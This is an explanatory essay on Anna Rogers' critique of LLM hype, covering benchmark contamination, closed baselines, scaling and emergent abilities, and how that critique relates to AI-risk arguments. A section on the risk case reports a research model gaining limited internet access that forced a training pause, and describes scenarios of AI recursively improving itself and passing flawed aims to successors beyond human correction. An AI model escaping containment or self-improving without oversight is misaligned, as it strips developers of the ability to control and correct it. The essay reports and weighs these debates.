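# Anna Rogers' critique of AI hype and its bearing on AI risk debates

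## Anna Rogers' case against hype in language-model research

Anna Rogers is a computational linguist at the IT University of Copenhagen who studies how language models work and how researchers test them. Researchers in this field, natural language processing (NLP), build and analyse software that handles human language. Rogers co-chaired the programme of the 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. The conference's special theme was a "reality check". Rogers is also co-editor-in-chief of ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review system for the society's conferences. Rogers therefore criticises the field from within, and most of the criticism concerns what researchers may conclude from test scores.

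Anna Rogers criticizes the hype around large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and similar products. She argues that much of what people say about these models goes beyond the evidence, and that companies make the evidence hard to get by keeping their training data secret. The data matter so much because of how developers build and test the models.

### Training and testing a language model

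An LLM works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a developer has the model predict missing or following tokens in a vast body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the right tokens become slightly more probable. Nobody writes the rules of grammar into the model, so whatever regularities it learns come from the text.

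Developers then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of a particular task or kind of behaviour. In-context or few-shot learning takes less computation. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern with no change to its weights.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A model can score well by recall if its training text contained the questions or close copies of them, an overlap researchers call contamination. Checking for it properly requires access to the training data. Outsiders can inspect neither the data nor the weights of a closed model such as GPT-4. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its developer may still keep the data secret.

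### A definition and five claims

Rogers made the case most fully with Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, start from the complaint that the field had no working definition of its main object. Theirs has three parts:

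1. An LLM models text and can generate it from some input.
2. It receives large-scale pretraining, with a proposed threshold of one billion tokens for English.
3. People use it for transfer learning: what it picked up in pretraining serves other tasks, through fine-tuning, prompting or some other method.

Rogers and Luccioni admit that the threshold is arbitrary. Their definition is unusual because "large" refers to the amount of text, while most people size a model by its number of parameters. TinyBERT, with only 4.4 million parameters, counts as a large language model because it learned from the same 3.3 billion tokens as the full-sized BERT, Google's 2018 model. Even a table of word-sequence frequencies qualifies if someone derives it from a corpus as big as Google Books. This will seem odd to anyone who thinks GPT-3 began something fundamentally new, but it fits their repeated argument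 that researchers neglect data.

Rogers and Luccioni then examine five common claims: that LLMs are robust, that they are the state of the art, that scale explains their performance, that they are general-purpose technologies in the economist's sense, and that they have emergent properties. They argue that each claim carries many caveats, which researchers repeat far less often than the claim itself, but they do not say that these claims are completely false. They also put the risks of LLMs outside the paper's scope, so the paper does not assess whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

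### What a "state of the art" score compares

The claim about the state of the art, meaning the best result anyone has achieved on a task, is the clearest example of how hidden data can spoil a comparison. Rogers and Luccioni observe that the phrase had come to be used for both fine-tuned models, which are trained on examples of the task, and few-shot models, which are given only a handful of examples in the prompt. On SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, few-shot GPT-3 averaged 71.8, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, reached 84.6. Yet papers that introduced new LLMs often reported only results with few or no examples, which gave the impression that no other evaluation mattered. Rogers and Luccioni broadly accept that pretrained models of this family were probably the best available once they were also fine-tuned.

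RoBERTa dates from 2019 and GPT-3 from 2020, so the gap between those scores is no guide to what a model can do in 2026. The reasoning about comparisons holds up better. When one model outscores another, it may have a better design, more training text, or training text that happened to include the test, and the score alone doesn't show which. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-4 beat fine-tuned models on six of seven verbal reasoning tasks, but did not identify those models or explain how it had selected them, so nobody could reproduce the result. GPT-4's place in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam was also much publicised, but critics soon objected to how the evaluators had scored it and raised possible contamination.

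As evidence that contamination was widespread, Rogers and Luccioni cite a collaborative index with 375 entries for various models and benchmarks, and a study in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better on older benchmarks than on newly released ones. Contamination would produce that pattern, but so would the newer benchmarks being harder.

Rogers and Luccioni doubt that evaluators can avoid the problem by writing new questions, because a "new" question may closely resemble something in the training text, and researchers lack good methods for finding resemblances beyond exact matches. They cite a study of much smaller datasets, *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020), which examined three popular benchmarks of factual questions. Each benchmark comes with its own training questions, none of which appeared word for word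 in the test set. Expert annotators compared 1,000 test questions from each benchmark with training questions that had similar answers. Between 28% and 34% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set, and most of the pairs differed by only one or two words, such as "plays" and "does" in two questions about who voices Max in *A Goofy Movie*.

These repeats raised the scores. On the Natural Questions benchmark, a version of the model BART that answered from memory got 67.6% of the repeated questions right, but only 0.8% of the questions whose answers had not appeared in training. This gap is not visible in its overall score of 26.5%, which was close to the 26.7% scored by a program that only looked up the most similar training question and copied its answer. The strongest system in the comparison, which could retrieve passages from Wikipedia, scored 71.3% on the repeated questions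 and 34.5% on those with new answers, so it did much more than repeat answers from training. Lewis and colleagues add that the questions without overlap tend to have less common answers, which probably explains part of the drop.

The 30% figure measures the overlap between a benchmark's test questions and its own training questions, not how many test questions appear in an LLM's pretraining data. Rogers and Luccioni use it as an analogy to warn that if near-copies escaped notice among tens of thousands of questions, they would be even harder to find among hundreds of billions of tokens. That is a sound reason to distrust a score that nobody can examine. How much contamination affects any particular score remains unknown, and for a closed model, only the developer can find out.

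### Money, access and the narrowing of research

Rogers and Luccioni connect the field's tolerance for such scores to its dependence on industry. They write that researchers who repeat the five claims uncritically contribute to narratives that business interests have shaped.

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) searched 78,187 NLP papers for authors at large technology companies. The share of papers with at least one such author rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022, and their headline figure for this growth in industry's presence is 180%. The method probably undercounts, because the list of companies came from the New York Stock Exchange and may leave out private firms such as OpenAI. At EMNLP, one of the field's biggest conferences, the share had reached about a quarter.

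Company funding reaches more researchers than company employment does. Among authors at the 2022 ACL conference whose details were online, 66% of faculty members had received company funding, and 74% of students had won an industry scholarship or done an internship. Abdalla and colleagues measured industry's presence but declined to judge whether it does harm. Their figures show that the field depends on companies, but a professor with a Google grant may be as sceptical as anyone, so the claim that this dependence steers research needs separate support.

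Rogers and Luccioni attribute a large part of the problem to cost. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, while noting that the true figure is unknown. Most university laboratories cannot afford to train or reproduce such models, so they study what companies choose to offer. Research then concentrates on one approach, and the field becomes less likely to develop alternatives or notice gaps in its knowledge. Results also become hard to reproduce, because a company can change or withdraw the model behind its interface, and a researcher who later gets a different answer will not know why.

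Rogers also objects that academics who test a commercial model help the company improve its product and pay to do so, often out of public grants. One American researcher told Rogers and Luccioni that the researcher's laboratory capped its spending on OpenAI's service at $10,000 a month and would sometimes have spent more without the cap.

The pair worry that if LLMs seem robust and able to acquire abilities nobody planned, people will see no need for a theory of what the models do or a specification of when they are safe to use. Companies may then deploy models without evidence that they work for people and languages poorly represented in the training data.

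The paper's argument about commercial influence is weaker than its points about cost and reproducibility, which do not depend on anyone's motives. A field can converge on one approach because money pushes it there or because the approach is better, so convergence alone does not show distortion. There is also commercial interest on the side of open models, since Hugging Face, Luccioni's employer, hosts the ones the paper recommends.

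### The rule on closed baselines

Rogers and colleagues had already proposed a remedy for research papers in their 2023 post *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline."

A baseline is the system that researchers compare a new method against. For some years BERT was the baseline almost everywhere in NLP, and after March 2023 many researchers began to use GPT-4 as one. A reviewer who insists on a comparison with GPT-4 forces the author to buy access to a system whose contents are unknown. If GPT-4 scores higher, nobody can tell whether its method is better or its training data included the test. Under the rule, reviewers can't require the comparison, but authors can still choose to run it.

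The post also makes a more sweeping claim, that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" for research and scientific publication. A year later, Rogers and Luccioni took a milder view, accepting that some analyses of closed models are useful. They named audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour. This exception makes sense, since only testing a product can show what it does to its users. For other research, they recommended the most transparent model that suits the question.

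### Closed models in 2026

Three years on, the rule has had one clear institutional success. ACL Rolling Review, the review system Rogers helps to run, tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), who note this guidance in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, know of no comparable policy at any other venue. But the surveys they cite show that many researchers work with closed models, and that the practice is often on the rise.

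Michaelov and colleagues also make the underlying argument more carefully. The first problem they raise is that a closed model may change while keeping its name. On a test of identifying prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can now repeat the experiment on GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of it.

The product is also more than a language model. The company may have added hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, so a good arithmetic score may be due to the calculator.

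Closed products also return only text, while many experiments need the probabilities the model assigns to words. Suppose a camper in a story forgot her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher may want to know whether the model gives "leaves", which is unlikely but physically possible, a higher probability than "water". With an open-weight model, the researcher can read both probabilities directly. Asking a chatbot which word is better is a different experiment, because it tests the chatbot's ability to answer questions about language.

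Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models in their present form are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or explains their behaviour. Open weights remove most of these obstacles, but to check for contamination researchers also need the training data, which a few projects such as OLMo and Pythia publish. So switching to models with downloadable weights, the usual remedy, addresses Rogers' complaint about reproducibility much better than her complaint about test questions hidden in training data.

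Secrecy now also covers evidence about the speed of AI development. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the outside evaluator METR access to internal data and documents for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI in research caused most of the acceleration. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

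A committee of British MPs asked for the full text. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

The METR study is close to the kind of audit that Rogers and Luccioni allow, and the public learned more from it than it would have from silence. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. These limits don't make the finding false, but they do mean that Rogers' complaint, which began with exam scores and leaderboards, now applies to a question that parliaments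 want answered.

The standard reply to Rogers is that the strongest models are closed, so a scientist who avoids them cannot study the most capable systems. Michaelov and colleagues answer that reported performance alone is no reason to choose a closed model, since the comparisons behind it are unreliable. That will satisfy a linguist who wants to know how a model handles grammar, but it is a poor answer for anyone who wants to know what AI can do now, as Michaelov and colleagues concede when they list the proper uses of closed models. One success is enough to prove that a system can do a task. If a closed model produces a mathematical proof, mathematicians can check it without knowing what the model was trained on. A single demonstration can likewise establish that a product is capable of harmful behaviour.

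The reply therefore refutes the sweeping claim in the 2023 post but not the rule about baselines, because that rule never prevented anyone from studying a closed model. The reply also places a burden on sceptics. When an open model fails a test in a university laboratory, the failure is evidence about that model, and a paper that presents it as a limit of LLMs in general omits a necessary qualification.

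## What AI enthusiasts and AI-risk advocates claim, and where Rogers stands

AI enthusiasts believe that current methods are producing, or will soon produce, general intelligence with large benefits. AI-risk advocates argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophes as severe as human extinction. Some people belong to both groups. Dario Amodei, for example, heads Anthropic, which sells AI models, and has also called for slower development.

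Rogers and Luccioni dispute the claims that scale explains what LLMs can do and that LLMs are a general-purpose technology, like electricity. These two claims support much of the enthusiasts' case.

### Scale and the bitter lesson

The argument from scale rests on the "scaling laws", which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. They describe how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as developers increase the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the computation used in training. If N is the number of parameters, loss is roughly proportional to N^(−α), where α is a small positive constant. Each tenfold increase in N therefore cuts the loss by about the same percentage, provided that the training text and computation also increase enough. A developer can fit this curve to small models and forecast a large model's loss before training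 it.

Enthusiasts often add the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In 2019 he argued that researchers should rely on search and learning instead of building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, because the methods that make the most of computation win in the long run. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview by a research group that tracks the industry, opens with the same view: "The story of AI progress is dominated by scale."

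Rogers and Luccioni accept that larger models tend to do better even when the design and training text stay the same, but they object that the famous models differ in several ways at once. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training text, while its 2022 model PaLM had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another rose from 70.1% with BERT to 95.7% with PaLM. PaLM was about 1,500 times larger, but it also had more than 200 times as much training text, which may have included the test.

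The quality of the text also matters, because cleaner and more varied text gives a model more knowledge as well as more practice. When a model does badly in some area, developers often collect or write examples to fix it. This adds human knowledge by hand, which Sutton advised against. Rogers and Luccioni also point to small models that did well after training on carefully chosen text, and to tasks on which larger models did no better. They conclude that an LLM's data limits what more computation can achieve. A chess program can generate new knowledge by playing against itself, but they argue that an LLM needs material made by people.

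This conclusion has held up less well than the rest. Developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and the training program reinforces whatever led to good answers. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), reports Kaplan's view that using reinforcement learning at large scale clearly improved what models can do in practice. When a computer can check the answers, as it can with much program code, the task is a lot like chess, and the model can produce much of its own training material. The 2024 argument holds up better for tasks where answers can't be checked automatically.

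Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, no longer treats scale as the main source of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, although computing power remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, 自由時報 reports. Anthropic did not publish which new algorithms it used or how much each contributed.

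Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that people in this debate usually count better data as "algorithmic progress", though the name is a bit misleading. Kaplan's statement may therefore cover data, unlike the explanation it replaces. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of data and model design. They trained small models on different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient.

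That is the best recent evidence for Rogers' complaint that the field neglects data, but it comes from very small models. The largest training runs in the experiment used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 in McCandlish's statement. Patel and Han warn that large models may depend less on careful selection of text, and that the main value of new designs may have been to make huge training runs possible. The newer text collections may also contain more of the benchmark questions, which would exaggerate the benefit of data.

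Algorithms are also hard to separate from scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes improvements that help large models a lot but small ones only a little. A company may also need a lot of computation to find an improvement, even if the final training run is modest. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

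Rogers and Luccioni were therefore right that scale is not all you need. But this does little to weaken the enthusiasts' forecasts, because a field with several sources of progress is less likely to stall when one runs out.

### Are LLMs a general-purpose technology?

Economists reserve the term "general-purpose technology" for a short list of inventions, such as the wheel, the printing press and electricity. Rogers and Luccioni use a definition by Richard Lipsey and Kenneth Carlaw, under which 24 technologies qualify. It has four criteria:

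1. People can recognise it as one generic technology.
2. Its use spreads through most of the economy.
3. It serves many purposes.
4. It has plenty of spillovers, meaning that it leads to changes well beyond its own industry.

In 2024 Rogers and Luccioni found it hard to say that LLMs met these criteria. They argued that LLMs were not one technology, that most economic activities did not use them, and that it was too early to judge the spillovers. They attributed ChatGPT's sudden popularity mainly to a simple interface on top of models that were already available. However, the studies they cited as evidence of low adoption date from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

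Adoption is now enormous in terms of users, with OpenAI reporting 1.2 billion a week in September 2026. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper by US Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, although adoption is growing rapidly among both consumers and firms. The second criterion therefore looks largely met if it refers to how many people and industries use LLMs, but not if it requires firms to have reorganised their work around them.

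LLMs most clearly meet the third criterion, since people use the same models for many purposes, including writing software, searching for information and helping with research. Whether they meet the first depends on where one draws the boundary. Rogers and Luccioni complain that "LLM" has no agreed meaning, but they supply a workable definition themselves, and electricity also took many forms, so a reasonable judge could call this criterion met.

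Spillovers, Lipsey and Carlaw's fourth criterion, remain the most disputed. Carollo and colleagues apply a different test, which requires wide diffusion, related innovations and continued improvement in the core technology, and judge that AI appears to pass. They cite new products built around the models and AI's contribution to research, including the recent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. These are the sort of effects that the spillover criterion requires. But Carollo and colleagues also find that AI has had little effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent rise in American productivity growth probably has older causes.

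In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) explains why a huge investment boom can be weak evidence of productivity gains. Furman, an economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the rush to build data centres. By this estimate, the construction had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment, or about 0.6% when the accompanying rise in share prices is included. Both figures measure the effect of extra spending and leave out any productivity workers gain from using AI. Furman calls the signs of that gain "debatable and not large".

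Furman is still an optimist. The Chinese business journalist 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* that Furman thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large gains, most have barely started, and some have become less productive while their staff experiment. Furman expects annual productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5%, and rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that he saw no "AI miracle" in the productivity figures.

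On balance, the 2024 verdict is out of date on the technology's uses and spread, but nobody has yet shown the economy-wide effect that leads people to compare the technology with electricity.

### The AI-risk advocates' case

AI-risk advocates are mostly concerned with what happens once AI systems do the work of improving AI, so their case does not depend on productivity figures having already risen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of its own development work to AI. If this trend goes far enough, and there is enough computing power, it leads to a system that designs its successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic writes that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. METR estimated that the pace of improvement at Anthropic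 had doubled, which is outside evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

That speed is dangerous when combined with uncertainty about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. If developers cannot tell whether a system has the right aims, and that system builds the next one, any mistake in its aims may carry over into a successor that people understand even less. Eventually the systems may be too capable for anyone to correct. Kaplan argues against recursive self-improvement without human oversight because of this uncertainty about alignment.

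Nobody can derive the likelihood of such a disaster from past frequencies, so estimates rest on judgement and depend heavily on who makes them. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila interviews David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped to establish the UK's AI Safety Institute and considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade, while judging current models to be low-risk.

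Advocates can also point to real failures of control. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The advocates' argument depends on containment being difficult, and the incident shows that a leading developer failed to contain one of its own models, though not that a model would try to seize power or be able to.

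They disagree about what to do. Amodei wants companies to coordinate on a slower pace. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff in October to leave the leading companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, the quantity used in the scaling laws, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a model could become much more capable without approaching the limit.

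Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies shift computing power from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. They estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle of self-improvement, by about a year, and call the delay "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover". They would use the year to put stronger rules in place.

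Few AI researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analyses 3,718 answers from researchers asked what worries them most about AI. About 3% mentioned existential risk. A larger group mentioned control or alignment, and far more mentioned how people use AI once it leaves the laboratory. Researchers were asked only for their greatest worry, so the answers don't show how many think extinction is possible but worry more about something else.

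### What Rogers has said about risk

Rogers has said little about any of this directly. The 2024 paper leaves risks outside its scope but comments on the term "frontier models", which some policy researchers define as highly capable models that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Rogers and Luccioni observe that only the danger is new in this definition, and that the people who proposed it admit the criterion is vague.

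In the paper, Rogers and Luccioni worry about more ordinary harm from companies deploying models without evidence of where they are safe. Errors fall hardest on people whose circumstances differ most from the training data. One of the paper's examples is asylum seekers who may lose their case because of a machine translation error, which Rogers and Luccioni write has already happened. Such failures can occur without superhuman AI if officials trust an unreliable system too much.

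Rogers comes closest to the extinction debate in the abstract of a 2023 talk, *A sanity check on emergent properties*. Rogers notes there that the mainstream story about LLMs credits them with emergent properties, "sometimes even dangerous enough to be considered existential risk to mankind", and replies that nobody has established that such properties exist, in the sense of things a model does without being trained to do them. In slides from 2024, Rogers asks who is responsible when people blame risks on emergence. A company can make a harm sound like nobody's fault by describing it as an unforeseeable property of its model.

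These remarks criticise one argument for catastrophic risk without implying that the risk is low. The paper, the abstract and Rogers' posts on the social network Bluesky between November 2024 and June 2025 contain no probability of extinction and no position on pausing AI. Rogers and Luccioni do write that they are not in favour of "stopping all work on LLMs", but in that passage they are asking researchers to keep pursuing other approaches, not discussing safety.

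### The more sweeping rejection by Bender and Hanna

Rogers does not necessarily agree with Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, who wrote *The AI Con*. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says that "boosters" and "doomers" both treat AI as real, imminent and inevitable, and differ only over whether it will solve all our problems or kill us all. On this view, a warning that a product could end humanity also advertises the product. Hanna thinks that asking for someone's probability of doom is the wrong question, because it draws attention away from present harms such as sexual deepfakes and automated targeting in war.

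Bender and Hanna are right that fear can serve as publicity. But a premise isn't false just because two rival groups share it, and a company's interest in a claim is a reason to check the claim but doesn't refute it. Their account of who the doomers are is also too narrow. Hanna says that doomers are not against building AI, citing as evidence that the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humanity may die out, works at OpenAI. But that author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024, the year before the scenario appeared. Krueger's appeal to governments and Larsen and Dean's plan to take computing power away from capabilities research don't fit her description either.

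Rogers is more selective than Bender, who says that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that the products do not do what their sellers promise. Rogers and Luccioni try to define what they are discussing, and accept that claims about it may be partly true. They cite Bender's earlier work on groups that training data represents poorly, and they share her suspicion of commercial narratives. But someone could accept everything in their paper and still take the risk of catastrophe seriously.

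### A shared demand for outside scrutiny

Rogers agrees with AI enthusiasts that pretraining works and that larger models tend to be better. She also shares the risk advocates' belief that developers should not be the only judges of their own models.

Many of the advocates now ask for outside checks. Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose how they use their computing power, and they want independent auditors to verify the figures. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) quotes Amodei's statement from September that "the public deserves to know what is going on" and asks companies to publish the computation behind each model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The company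 also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access as its own risk assessors.

But Rogers wants other scientists to be able to repeat the work and inspect the training data, and none of these proposals would let them. An auditor with confidential access can warn the public about a dangerous model without revealing how it works, which suits an advocate who fears that the details would speed up competitors.

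## Whether language models have emergent properties, and what that means for risk

Some people fear that larger models will have abilities nobody expected, which researchers often call "emergent". If useful abilities appear without warning as models grow, dangerous ones may too, and outside auditors can test only for abilities they think a model might have. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that even members of the US Congress have discussed emergent capabilities, and that confusion over the term has often hampered such discussions.

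### Four meanings of one word

Rogers and Luccioni found that researchers use "emergent" for at least four things:

1. an ability that a model shows although nobody explicitly trained it for that ability;
2. an ability that a model learned from its pretraining data;
3. an ability that small models lack and larger models have;
4. an ability that appears suddenly, at a model size nobody could have foreseen.

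Rogers and Luccioni reject the idea that whatever a model learns in pretraining is emergent. Models are supposed to learn from their training data, so the word "learned" would do. In the lecture slides *Facts on LLMs*, Rogers (2025) asks, "can we just say 'machine learning'?"

The definition of emergence by model size comes from a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Jason Wei and colleagues. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes a typical case, three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

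Rogers and Luccioni object that small models can sometimes do a supposedly emergent task if researchers help them, for instance by reformatting the input. They admit that this can be a lot of help, but argue that published few-shot results often depend on carefully chosen prompts too. Their more serious objection is that the training data may contain material resembling the test. If models of every size saw such material, the largest would still do best, because it has the most capacity to learn from it. An ability found only in large models may then have been learned from data like any other. Size would still affect performance, though, so anyone predicting what a larger model will do has to allow for it.

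### Sudden jumps and the choice of score

Rogers and Luccioni reject the definition based on sudden jumps partly because of an argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). The argument starts from the scaling laws, under which loss falls smoothly as language models grow. As loss falls, the probability p of getting each token right rises; in the paper's simple mathematical model, p = e^(−loss). If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, and errors on different tokens are independent, the language model gets credit with probability p^L.

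Take a sum with a five-digit answer, and count each digit as one token:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

The model improves by the same amount at each step, as the first two columns show, but a researcher who counts only fully correct answers sees almost no improvement and then a sudden jump. A small test makes the jump look sharper. When accuracy per digit is 0.3, the model gets about one answer in 400 right, so it will probably score zero on a test with 100 questions.

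Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different digits are not really independent, but the curves from this simple model resemble the published ones. They then tested GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Performance on the longer answers rose sharply at the largest sizes when they counted only exact answers, but smoothly when they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

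Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests on which other researchers had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give full credit or none. They could also create an "emergent ability" on purpose by applying an all-or-nothing score to a simple network that reconstructs images.

Wei replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people need exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of no use. Wei would welcome a smooth score that could predict the jumps in exact answers, but had seen no substantial evidence that one exists. In his team's data, loss improved among small models while their accuracy stayed near chance, and the team could not use this improvement to predict when accuracy would rise. When models transliterated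 words into the phonetic alphabet, even the loss had a sharp bend. The computer scientist Tianshi Li made the related objection in Quanta Magazine (2024) that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when, so in that sense the abilities are "still unpredictable".

Rogers and Luccioni answer that if the jump comes from the scoring rule, it isn't specific to LLMs, since a very simple network shows it too. They think the lack of data is an even bigger problem, because nobody has tested enough model sizes to call the jumps sharp. Developers tend to release models in a few sizes, such as 13, 70 and 150 billion parameters, and results from sizes in between would probably show a smooth curve.

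Wei concedes that a finer range of sizes might show this, but still sees a striking difference in predictability. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's results from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, while other abilities can't be forecast even from models trained with half the computation. Rogers and Luccioni point out that OpenAI knew in advance which result it wanted to forecast and designed its training to make forecasting easier, which nobody had done for the BIG-Bench tests.

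Schaeffer and colleagues show that a jump in a score need not reflect an abrupt change inside the model, which is a good reason to distrust graphs that seem to show abilities appearing suddenly. Rogers and Luccioni's point about GPT-4 is only partly reassuring. If good forecasts require developers to choose the target in advance, they can prepare for the dangers they thought to test but may still miss others.

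### Abilities with no source in the data

Rogers cares most about the remaining definition, an ability that nobody explicitly trained the model for. Rogers and Luccioni distinguish two readings of it. On the strict reading, the model saw no training data for the ability. On the weak reading, the training data may have taught the ability, as long as the developers were unaware of it.

Chess is their example of the weak reading. ChatGPT could produce plausible-looking chess moves, though many were illegal. This is to be expected of a model trained on web text, because the web contains a vast number of chess transcripts. If that counts as emergence, they write, training an LLM is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web".

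No one can yet show that language models have emergent properties in the strict sense, though that would be the more interesting finding. Researchers would have to prove that nothing in the training data could have been the basis for the model's output. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model. Even when the data are public, researchers have no good method for tracing an output to related training text that it doesn't copy. Rogers and Luccioni therefore call emergence in the strict sense a hypothesis, "if not wishful thinking".

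At least one later claim of emergence has met this kind of objection. Researchers paired LLMs in a naming game and reported that the models spontaneously developed shared conventions, as people do. In *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, Barrie and Tornberg (2025) found that the models recognised the structure of the game, and argued that the models were reproducing conventions from their pretraining data.

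The strict reading has its own problem, because it is hard to see what result could ever satisfy it unless someone specifies how closely training text must relate to a task to count as a source of the ability. In one of her slides, Rogers asks when translation between English and French would count as an emergent property of GPT-3. The training text might have to contain no French texts paired with English ones, no bilingual word lists, or no French at all. Translation would be impossible without any French, but if the training text contains a lot of it, a sceptic can always point to a possible source.

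Rogers also cites *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023), a study of 18 models by Sheng Lu and colleagues. They asked how well LLMs work without examples in the prompt and without instruction tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions). According to Rogers, they concluded that in-context learning accounts for nearly all of the supposedly emergent abilities. Instruction tuning helps a model use in-context learning better but does not produce such abilities on its own.

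If Lu and colleagues are right, larger models mostly get better at using the examples and instructions people give them. That would somewhat reassure anyone who fears that a model will develop dangerous skills unprompted, but people who want to do harm can write the prompts themselves. The study also predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence about skills that models now acquire through trial and error.

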